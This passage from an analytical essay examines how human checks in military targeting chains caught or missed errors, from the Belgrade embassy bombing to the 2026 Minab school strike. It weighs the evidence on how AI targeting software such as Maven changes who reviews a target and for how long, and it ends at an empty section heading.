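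Another controller on the AWACS would have been one more person with the same information and no clear duty to use it. Making one of the existing crew responsible for warning fighters about helicopters would have helped more. Checking the helicopters' schedule was easy. *Friendly Fire in Northern Iraq* (Bolger, 2022) describes how a special operations commander in Turkey heard that F-15s had shot down two Hinds. Nobody had seen a Hind in the area for two years, and he had recently flown with the Black Hawk crews. He asked a colleague to compare the place and time of the shootdown with the schedule, and soon concluded that the aircraft were not Hinds.

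He made that check after the helicopters were down. Officials told GAO that the helicopters had posed no threat, so the pilots could have waited for someone to make it beforehand. Within a day, commanders began adding helicopter flight times to the daily orders for all aircraft, so that pilots had the information directly and didn't rely on a controller to remember it.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

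On 7 May 1999, an American B-2 dropped five bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring 20 staff. The planners, who had weeks to check the target, meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency about 300 metres away. The two fullest accounts of the error come from the government responsible. *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (Pickering, 1999) gives senior American diplomat Thomas Pickering's explanation to China, and *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (Tenet, 1999) gives CIA director George Tenet's explanation to Congress.

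The CIA had the target agency's street address but needed coordinates. An intelligence officer took the numbers of known buildings on parallel streets and assumed the target's street followed the same pattern. Soldiers can use this method to navigate roughly on the ground, but it is not accurate enough for targeting a bomb. The CIA reviewed the proposal in three meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had located the building. The file carried no warning about the location, so later reviewers assumed it was accurate.

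Military staff in Europe compared the coordinates on the target sheet with a database entry made by analysts at the mapping agency. Tenet called this "circular", since it could catch a copying error but not a wrong building. Staff also checked for embassies and other protected sites nearby, but three years after the Chinese embassy had moved, their databases still listed its old address, about four miles away. Pickering said that the target databases and the list of places not to hit "were not independently constructed", so both contained the same mistake. Satellite pictures showed no flag or seal to identify the building as an embassy. Under the dependence formula, these checks were close to completely dependent, and more staff using the same databases would probably have approved the target too.

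Someone who knew where the new embassy was could have stopped the strike. American diplomats had visited it, and some CIA and Pentagon employees knew its location. The address was in the phone book and a 1997 intelligence report, but nobody had copied it into the databases. The planners did not ask anyone who knew the city because they were not looking for an embassy and did not know one was nearby.

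An intelligence officer whose job did not include targeting nearly caught the mistake. He heard about the proposal by chance and remembered reading, a few years earlier, that the procurement agency was a block away from the marked building. On 4 May, he called an officer in Naples who was responsible for the target. That evening he found information that supported his doubt, but he left for training on 6 May without passing it on. When he returned on the afternoon of 7 May, he learned that the bombing was planned for that night. He called Naples again and reached another officer, but the aircraft was already on its way.

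The people in Europe later said they had understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but still belonged to the agency. The New York Times reported a similar account from a Pentagon spokesman, who said the officer had called the target appropriate but "maybe not the best". The officer never suspected that the building was an embassy, but his doubt about it was reason enough to delay a strike on an office that was unlikely to move.

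This incidental check worked until the officer had to persuade someone to act. He had independent evidence and three days, but no authority over the target and no set procedure for putting it on hold. Julian Dixon, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, argued that even if the officer had stopped the bombing, this would not have shown that the system worked. He was right, because the next mistake might not have reached someone who happened to remember the address.

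### USS Gettysburg and the jets from its own carrier

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets from USS Harry S. Truman, the aircraft carrier it was operating with in the Red Sea. One missile hit a jet just after its crew ejected, and the other passed a plane's length or two behind its target. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's investigation.

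Two systems that could have identified the jets, IFF and the Link 16 data network, had been failing for weeks. Link 16 went down for about three hours that evening and came back roughly two hours before the shots. During the night, commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend against drones. This surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to raise his concern. Later, people on the Gettysburg came to believe every friendly aircraft had landed, and the two Super Hornets appeared as "unknown".

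Investigators found that the crew expected Link 16 and IFF to be working properly. This would have made the lack of a friendly label look like evidence of an enemy, although it could also have meant broken equipment. The carrier's count of jets still in the air would have been a check that did not depend on either system.

A lawyer was the first on the strike group's staff to give a warning, after noticing friendly symbols on what others had identified as an enemy cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. But both launches came within about a minute of the lawyer's observation, so even a prompt order might not have saved the first jet. The cruiser also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire. If that was because somebody recognised the jet in time, the crew also caught an error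 that night.

The Gettysburg had enough people, but investigators found that Hodges had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), a summary by U.S. Fleet Forces Command, refers to a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning that the people around him did not challenge him strongly enough. The cruiser and the carrier had been apart for nearly 60% of their time at sea, and an official on the strike group staff wished they had trained together for longer than two days. Someone on the carrier with a list of airborne jets and an open line to the captain would probably have helped more than another sailor in the same room as him.

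The threat was real, since the Houthis in Yemen had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times. But investigators found that Hodges's decision to fire was neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given the information he had, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s*. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that officials also said the loss was preventable despite the pressure of combat. In 1988, Crowe judged that Rogers had acted reasonably in making a broadly similar error. Investigators' views about blame are therefore a poor guide to how hard a mistake was to catch.

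### Why accident reports cannot give a catch rate

In all four failures, somebody either had the information needed to catch the error or could have obtained it quickly. But accident reports cover only the errors that got through, so they would look like this even if people in a kill chain nearly always spoke up. A chain that stops 996 of 1,000 errors and one that stops four of eight would each have four disasters and four investigations, though their catch rates are 99.6% and 50%.

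The same problem affects the causes investigators identify. On the Vincennes, a senior officer trusted his subordinates without checking his screen. He had probably done so many times before without harm, and Crowe pointed out that nobody can double-check every report in a battle. To judge whether such trust is a bad habit, we would need to know how often it worked and what officers did with the time they saved. Witnesses may also have reasons not to tell the whole truth. Leveson and colleagues note that the F-15 pilots gave their accounts while under investigation for negligent homicide, and that the lead pilot had forgotten to switch on his cockpit recorder.

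Tenet said that NATO hit many hundreds of targets over 78 days with very few errors, but that is weak evidence that the reviews caught mistakes if nearly all the proposed targets were already sound. A good record can also make people less careful. Pickering said that so many earlier locations had been correct that nobody questioned the one in Belgrade.

*Social Redundancy in Cross-Collaboration* (Bakx, 2010), a thesis on Apache helicopter crews, cites political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that a backup makes failures less visible by compensating for them. For example, a commander whose radio operators quietly correct ten grid references a week may see no wrong ones and conclude that the operators are unnecessary.

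### What near misses add

Reports of near misses could fill part of this gap, and there were some before the Black Hawk shootdown. In October 1993, six months before it, helicopter pilots complained that fighters were locking their radars on to them too often. They asked for a way to talk to the fighter pilots, but new radios came only after the accident. About a week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots at first ignored an order from the senior officer on the AWACS to break off an intercept that might have been a trap. The director of air operations reminded pilots to report to that officer, but the accident board never learned of the reminder.

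A count of those radar locks would have shown how often fighters nearly made a mistake. It would have overstated the danger, since a pilot can lock on to an aircraft without meaning to shoot, but it would have included successful identifications as well as the one that failed.

Bakx looked for caught errors in ordinary work. She spent time with a European Apache unit, interviewed six of the nine pilots in one group and five senior staff, and watched training and mission recordings, including one full combat mission. She concentrated on navigation and asked pilots to recall times when one had corrected the other or stepped in. They recalled many, which is some evidence that accident reports leave out a lot of successful checking. But she did not count the corrections or the mistakes that both pilots missed. Two people sharing a cockpit can also interrupt each other more easily than an analyst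 in Washington can interrupt an officer in Naples. Bakx herself warned against trusting such checks blindly.

Even a careful count would need correcting for unlogged catches and unnoticed wrong strikes. If crews logged 30 catches and investigators found two wrong strikes, the catch rate would appear to be 94%. If the crews had logged only a third of their catches, the true rate would be about 98%. If they had logged every catch but another 20 wrong strikes had gone unnoticed in enemy territory, the true rate would be about 58%.

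## What AI targeting software takes out of the chain

The officer who doubted the Belgrade target in 1999 had to telephone Naples because the people responsible for the target worked on a different continent. The Maven Smart System puts much of the information such people need, and many of the tasks they do with it, on one screen. This removes a lot of copying and forwarding, but it also changes who looks at a target before a strike and for how long.

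The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. "Maven" covers several efforts, including models that recognise objects in images. The Maven Smart System is the platform where people see and use the results. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, is one of the fullest public descriptions of the system. It draws on video demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents.

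Maven had a reported 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir claims the number doubles every six months, which would mean about 80,000 a year later. In March 2026, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, told officials that Maven would become a program of record, a formally approved programme in the Pentagon's budget. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that every command in the Marine Corps has had access since October. The Marines have also replaced their manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application, so the software is taking over the work of relaying information outside targeting too.

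### From the drone's camera to the damage report

Before Maven, an analyst trying to tell whether a lorry in drone footage was carrying a missile launcher might have had to consult several systems that could not exchange data, and even collect printouts from terminals in different places. Maven shows drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which CSIS cites. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, said people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

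The software does most of that gathering and doesn't miscopy digits. It can also place two conflicting reports about the lorry side by side. But an analyst who had to fetch both reports would probably have read them, while one who sees two symbols on a crowded map may not open either report.

In the detection step, image-recognition models search the video and draw a yellow box around the lorry. The analyst reviews the label instead of searching the video. Often the software replaces nobody, because no analyst was watching that video. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than analysts could view, and the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. The model checks whether the lorry looks like the launchers it was trained on, while an analyst with enough time can also ask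 why a launcher would be parked at a vegetable market.

If the analyst nominates the lorry as a target, the request moves to the next person's screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said this work used to take eight or nine systems, "where humans were literally moving detections left and right", a description that closely fits a relay role. Large language models can now search documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections, so they could also look for evidence against a nomination. CSIS does not describe any automatic check of whether an old database entry is still true, although much of the system's design is secret.

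Next, the software ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could attack the lorry, comparing their distance, fuel and time to strike. Staff used to compare these options by hand. A program can apply the same limits to every option without getting tired. The user can also see friendly forces and civilian populations on the same map, but only those included in the data.

The request then goes to a commander for approval, as before. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes software that sends the request up the chain of command but leaves the decision to people. A commander can watch the video instead of relying on someone's summary. That removes a possible distortion, but it may also remove the person who had to understand the case well enough to summarise it.

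After the strike, users watch the result through the same video feeds and store the damage assessment in the same system. If the video led everyone to mistake the lorry for a launcher, they will probably see a destroyed "launcher" afterwards. Somebody outside the system may have to find out what was in the lorry. In July 2026, Turse reported in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon had got rid of important civilian-protection staff and a database of records, and had built an AI assistant to make the work faster. An army with fewer people looking for wrong strikes will find fewer of them, which makes its catch rate look better than it is.

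### One approval from sensor to weapon

Palantir's software can shorten the chain further. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan's report for the defence publisher Janes, describes conversations with company representatives in May 2026. Parts of the platform can run automatically to the point where one person approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved the target and passed on the targeting information by phone or tablet.

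In another example, the software sent a message over the Link 16 data network directly to an aircraft's fire control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm the attack by releasing the missile. Two people still had to act, but a pilot who receives a target this way may never hear anyone describe it. As in the Army's 1975 artillery test, a position without a description gives the receiver little to compare with the view outside. The software could send a description and a picture with the coordinates, and a pilot with time to look at them might be better informed than one who only heard a voice on the radio.

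In a longer chain, an officer may approve a doubtful target expecting others to examine it before anyone fires, but in a shortened chain, where the firing circuit is already connected, that approval may be the last examination. The Patriot director in 2003 gave an order with a similar misunderstanding of what would follow.

Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's defence business in Britain, told Janes that a human remains in the loop and that each military decides how far to automate, within the law. A representative described one such automated strike as one "that works". A successful strike shows that the connection works, but an army would need many trials, some with wrong targets, to learn how often the approver notices the error.

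### Twenty people and two thousand

The most repeated figure about Maven is that about 20 people can do the work of 2,000. It comes from Probasco, who wrote that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used a cell of roughly 20 people to match the performance of a famous targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The earlier cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". CSIS repeated the comparison. A summary accompanying CSET's podcast page *The Maven Smart System and the Future of Military AI* (2024) says that the corps can now target artillery as efficiently with "two thousand fewer servicemembers".

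Nobody removed 2,000 people from a chain, although that wording suggests it. The corps reached its result in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which soldiers find, identify and fire at practice targets, beginning with simulations and ending with live ammunition. The comparison is between the corps in training and a different organisation that was fighting a war 20 years earlier.

Probasco gives no source for the 2,000 figure and does not define the performance that the two cells shared. The study is based on interviews, data from the corps and a visit to a development exercise in June 2023. It is also unclear whom each count includes. The 2003 cell may have "benefitted from" people who worked elsewhere. The smaller cell had help from Palantir engineers working alongside the soldiers and from software that at least 21 companies had contributed to. If only the larger count includes supporting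 staff, a ratio of a hundred to one is too high.

The reduction in staff could still be very large, because replacing eight or nine systems with one should free many people who moved data between them. But the study measured how efficiently the corps could target and didn't report either cell's escape rate. Two cells could process targets equally fast while one let through ten times as many errors.

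Army leaders wanted to go further, to a thousand decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If 20 people divided those decisions equally, did nothing else and never checked one another, they would have 72 seconds for each. That may be enough time to dismiss an obvious farm tractor, but not to find out whether a barracks has become a school.

The speed figures from the Iran war have a similar gap. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. Stanley gives a figure of more than 2,000 for the first 96 hours, so about half of those strikes came on the first day. Planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war, which would explain that pattern. If so, the total doesn't show how fast Maven can take a newly found target through the whole chain. An anonymous official told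 Manson that language models increase targeting speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition, but neither multiple accounts for the number of wrong targets.

### How well the software recognises what it sees

Early Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%, according to figures from Manson's book cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). In February 2024, Manson reported in Bloomberg Businessweek that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, against about 60% for Maven. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so these figures don't show that people outperform the software US forces used in 2026.

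A single percentage would also leave out much of what a commander needs to know. A model that finds every launcher but marks half of all lorries as launchers has a very different effect from one that misses a few launchers but marks no lorries.

The exercises provide better evidence of how people and models can work together. Soldiers told Probasco that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and had worked with its developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. They could catch these errors because they could look at the pictures themselves and recognise what was in them. This kind of checking works best against a fault that affects many detections at once, since one wrong label among hundreds of correct ones would be much harder to spot.

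A correct detection can also lead to a wrong strike. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was pointed at the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a passenger, said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm.

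The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was about who was in it and where it was going. Before Maven, that mistake might never have happened, because nobody would have seen the vehicle. A better detector gives people later in the chain more possible targets to judge, and they may need more time or information to keep the number of wrong strikes from rising.

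Updates to the software can make old measurements useless. CSIS reports that Maven's language functions ran on Anthropic's Claude model until a contract dispute in 2026 led President Trump to order federal agencies to stop using it within six months. Reitich's experiments with Llama and Mistral showed that changing the revising model can turn a useful review into a harmful one. An army that replaces a model should therefore measure its catch rate again.

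### Machine plans against human plans

The US Air Force tested people against software in a series of 2025 experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In DASH 2, six companies and a team of Air Force programmers wrote software to choose the best available weapon for a given target. DefenseScoop reports that the Air Force counts this as one of 52 choices that people make during operations. Human teams then competed against teams that used the software, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. DASH 3 tested fuller plans that also had to account for risk, fuel, timing and routes, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

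| Experiment | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3, time | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| DASH 3, share of plans that were viable | 48% | 97% for the best software |

Breaking Defense (2025) calculated that the software in DASH 2 was about 400 times as fast per plan as people. But Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team behind the experiment, said that not all of the software's plans would work. Some proposed infrared-guided weapons without properly accounting for the weather, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* nevertheless put the software's accuracy on par with people's. These statements can both be true if many of the human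 plans would not have worked either, and the 48% in DASH 3 makes that likely.

The 97% figure is for the best software, while the 48% figure is for human performance in general, so the gap between typical software and a typical team may be narrower, but the result is still strong. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted it with the subtle errors in earlier tests, and Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, said his team saw no invented information (hallucinations). If people's plans fail half the time and software's plans fail 3% of the time, an army is probably making a bad trade by keeping people in this job for the mistakes they catch.

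The DASH 2 errors also differed from human slips. One adjustment to one algorithm would have raised its share of valid plans from 70% to more than 90%, so at least two thirds of its invalid plans had the same cause. Generating more plans repeats such a fault until somebody finds it, and then the fix applies to every plan. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Nobody in a battle will read 300 plans, so the program that ranks them has to do much of the checking.

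These experiments began with the targets already chosen, so a plan to bomb the wrong building could count as viable if it was efficient and well timed. The results are therefore a good argument for automating the pairing of weapons with targets, but they don't show what happens to wrong targets when the people earlier in the chain are removed.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars has tried to examine results in the field. Shabibi's investigation, which Airwars published with The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), compares alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after December 2017, when, according to Manson, Maven arrived at an air base there. The deaths per strike below are calculated from the counts in Bot Mutiny.

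| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the extra strikes and about 19 from a higher death rate per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from one in seven to one in five, but one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, so the rise could easily be chance.

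Other changes in 2017 make it even harder to isolate Maven's effect. President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities shortly before the software arrived. The government loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and relied more on private contractors. Looser rules could have produced more strikes and more deaths per strike even without the software.

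Maven may have contributed too, since its purpose was to find more targets and speed up targeting. It could have increased the number of deaths without making any single strike less careful. To separate the causes, researchers would need to compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The Intercept acknowledges that this makes firm conclusions nearly impossible. Its claim that there is no evidence of AI reducing harm is fair on these figures, but they don't prove that AI increased harm either.

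### Whether the lost delay was a check

Kevin Baker argued in The Guardian in March 2026, after a strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab, that people used to notice mistakes during the delay that targeting software removes. He wrote that organisations need someone inside the process to "recognize when the categories no longer fit the case" (quoted in The Texas Orator, a student publication, 2026). His claim is about incidental checks, and it fits Stanley's description of people moving detections between eight or nine systems, because each person had at least a moment to look at what they were moving.

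None of the measurements counts how often people in the intermediate roles noticed anything. DASH 3 weakens the broad version of Baker's argument, that delay itself helps, because people who took 19 minutes still produced mostly unworkable plans and were no more accurate than the software. A narrower version still holds, that delay helps if somebody uses it to consult evidence the rest of the chain lacks. The Belgrade officer did this, although the delay alone did not save the embassy.

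The software can process far more text than any staff could read, as its defenders point out. Officials told Terrill that Maven processes about 6 million pages a day. At two minutes a page and eight hours a day, reading them would take 25,000 people. More data can expose a wrong target if some of it is independent of the original error. In Belgrade, the embassy's new address was in the phone book, which a program could have searched in seconds. But if the phone book is missing and the other 178 sources all draw on the same old database, their agreement adds no evidence that the target is correct.

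They also argue that the software frees people to exercise judgement. CSIS writes that it can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", and a Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology is critical to protecting civilians. Cukor's 97% figure makes the argument plausible, because analysts who no longer spend their day collecting data could use that time to think about targets.

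That argument is harder to reconcile with the staffing figure. If 2,000 people each spent 3% of their time on analysis, they did as much of it as 60 full-time analysts. A cell of 20 can supply at most a third of that, even if the software does all the gathering. Both inputs are rough, and Cukor was not describing the 2003 cell in particular. Software can also do some of the analysis. But an army that uses the saved hours to cut staff or attack more targets cannot also count those hours as extra human judgement.

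In the dispute over Minab, Lawfare, a site on law and national security, argues that the problem is how the Defense Department used AI, not AI's presence in the kill chain. The exercises give this some support, because the same software worked when soldiers had the skill and permission to switch off a failing algorithm. A commander could keep Maven's search and planning tools, process fewer targets an hour, and have an analyst use the extra time to look for evidence that a target is wrong.

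## The Minab school strike, check by check

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles destroyed Shajareh Tayyebeh, an elementary school in Minab, a town about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. US target records still listed the building as part of the base, although an analyst had noticed years earlier that it no longer was.

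According to an AP reconstruction, bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and teachers in Minab phoned parents to ask them to collect their children early. Many children were still waiting when the first missile hit at around 11:20. Witnesses quoted by Airwars (2026) said a second hit within about a minute, near a prayer room where staff had moved some of the pupils.

Counts of the dead differ. Airwars has identified 157 of them by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and gives that as a minimum. In April, Minab's prosecutor revised the official total from 168 to 156, including 120 pupils and a fetus. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) gives the earlier total of 168 and an official count of "at least 110" children, though the 66 boys and 54 girls it lists add up to 120. Iranian authorities told The New York Times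 that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). CNN cites Iranian state media for a toll of 168 children and 14 adults, perhaps because someone mistook the earlier total for the number of children. The counts from Airwars and the prosecutor are probably the most reliable, since both are based on names, and they nearly agree.

### An investigation that remains unpublished

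Most of what is known about the cause comes from leaks. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry pointed to US responsibility. The Washington Post (2026) added that the likely cause was an intelligence error on the target list. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation into how the mistake happened, according to NPR (2026).

A general from outside Central Command, the headquarters running the war, submitted a first version of the report in April, according to members of Congress. On 19 May, the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries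 the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited Bloomberg as reporting that advisers to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had told staff to hold the report until after 3 November at the earliest. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it by early December.

The public therefore has to rely largely on anonymous officials describing a document that outsiders cannot read. Some of these officials may have seen only part of it, or may work for an organisation it criticises. But several newsrooms with different sources have reported that the target record was out of date, so that part of the account is fairly secure, though the details of who ignored what are less so.

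### The analyst's note

A 2013 satellite image shows the school and the base in one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Common Dreams' summary of CNN's reporting. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the administration, summarises Bloomberg's September report, the most detailed account of the internal review. According to that summary, a 2018 image already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

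AP found that the school was still inside the same outer wall as the base. A record describing the whole compound as military would therefore have been partly right, and probably harder to doubt than one that was completely wrong.

In 2019, an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note did not reach the people developing targets. This account comes from The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. A US official similarly told AP that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the discovery did not spread far enough. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources.

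The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs the target database, which is called the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its planned successor, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), is meant to automate more of this but is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. In 2020, Congress's investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) warned of long-standing deficiencies.

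This check existed, but however good the analyst was at noticing changes, its catch rate for this error was zero because nobody corrected the record. The officer who doubted the Belgrade target in 1999 knew whom to telephone, whereas the Minab analyst made the discovery seven years before the strike, probably with no attack pending and nobody in particular to warn.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2016 standards called for fresh vetting when someone observed a significant change in what a site did. Someone had observed such a change, but the observation and the target record were in different systems. For the check to work, the observation would have had to go to the target's record automatically and stay open until a named person accepted it or explained why it was wrong. Without the required response, it might have ended up in a comment field that nobody acted on.

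An employee could also have done this job by comparing new notes in the intelligence tool with the target database once a month. That employee would only have relayed information, but might have prevented the strike by copying one line. Here, the missing link between two databases did more damage than a clerk's occasional typing errors would have.

### Reviews of an old record

Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database, according to The Decoder. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the site was probably on a list of fixed targets that Central Command had maintained for decades. Former military officials told Albergotti that reviewers would normally look at such targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they saw anything odd, they could ask for software to compare satellite images taken at different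 times. It is unclear whether anyone requested this comparison.

It is also unclear whether Central Command used the optional step of target vetting. It reviewed targets before the war, but that review may have been only validation, which relies on the description in the folder. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign, but that expectation isn't evidence that vetting took place.

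The dates don't quite fit the usual explanation that reviewers were looking at old pictures. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, says the imagery was seven years old, which would put it around 2019. By then, the school's fence, separate entrance and playground markings were already there. If that date is right, the reviewers had a picture of a school and didn't recognise it. Albergotti's sources call the changes subtle, and they may have been to someone checking whether a familiar base was still at its coordinates. Alternatively, the reviewers may have relied on the written record, or the date may be wrong. CNN's sources say that some targets were based on decade-old intelligence.

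In any of these cases, repeating the review added little. A reviewer who expects a base, because the record and the last reviewer both describe one, will probably approve it again. In the terms of Swain and Guttmann's handbook, the dependence between these reviews was high. The reviews took place without access to anything that could contradict the record.

A useful review would have compared a new image with an old one and checked a source outside the target database. An image from December 2025 appeared to show people playing in the school yard, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Targeting experts suggested to the Los Angeles Times that software could check targets against public services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person. This would take little effort, but an enemy who knew about the check could invent a school to protect a base. The software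 should therefore be able to hold a target for a closer look, but not remove it from the list by itself.

Doctrine may make vetting optional, but the law of war requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, as Human Rights Watch notes. It would be hard to argue that an internet search and a recent satellite image were infeasible for a fixed building that had been on a list for years.

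### The warnings

According to CNN's sources, both databases, MIDB and MARS, carried warnings that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. This comes from 袁 (2026), *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a summary of CNN's report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform staff used to develop targets.

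Senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes. A later CNN report by Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, repeated this and cited two sources who said the reason was "expediency" in the rush to provide targets for the start of the war. If they are right, this check was present and commanders overrode it. None of these sources gave a name, and the commanders' explanation is not public.

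The warnings apparently covered many targets, which made them easier to dismiss. An old record may still be correct. If 500 records carry the same alert and only one describes a school, a commander can't tell from the alert which one it is. Ignoring all 500 would still be reckless, but finding the wrong ones requires somebody to check each record.

Staff did update some of them. Under pressure from senior Pentagon officials to produce targets quickly, they began with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that posed the most direct threat to US forces. That was a sensible use of scarce time, because information about a mobile launcher goes out of date within hours. The mistake was to strike the less urgent targets before anyone had updated them, when they could have waited because a building will usually still be there a week later. If commanders worried that boats and equipment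 would leave a naval base once the war began, they should have had the base's information updated sooner rather than attack it on old information.

Under this pressure, the warning would have worked only if it kept a target off the strike list until someone had looked at recent evidence. Commanders might still need a way to override it in an emergency. If they had needed to override it one target at a time and give a reason for each, approving hundreds of stale records would have taken some effort, and investigators would have a list of the decisions.

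### The civilian harm staff

Under a 2022 plan, the Pentagon had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, according to Lawfare. Hegseth then cut these staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Bloomberg, citing officials involved in the review, reported that no civilian harm specialist looked at the Minab site before the strike.

One reviewer could not have made up for the nine who were missing. If one reviewer had worked all 24 hours of the first day, each of the roughly 1,000 targets that US forces struck would have received about 86 seconds of review. Ten reviewers could have spent about 14 minutes on each target, which might have been enough time to notice a playground.

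If the review had started before the war, ten people working normal hours and spending 20 minutes on each target would have needed just over four days to check 1,000 targets, compared with more than eight weeks for one person. The larger team could have reviewed the whole list during the build-up. But it would also have needed recent images and the authority to hold a target. Without these, its notes might have gone unread, as the analyst's did.

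The cuts also affected another check, the Pentagon's "no-strike lists" of hospitals, schools and other protected sites. Wes Bryant worked at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a Pentagon office that Congress ordered in 2022. He told AP that shrinking the office stopped its work on updating the lists. The Belgrade embassy bombing showed that a no-strike list can catch a wrong target only if somebody compiles it from different evidence than the target database.

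Bryant also said that the list was well known to be out of date when he worked there. So the cuts did not create the problem. The analyst's note was already three years old when the office opened, and the larger staff did not find or correct the record before Hegseth took over. They might have done so in another year, or after a reminder that war was close. An unnamed former Pentagon official probably overstated the case in telling AP that the strike was a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

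### The check that staff expected from Maven

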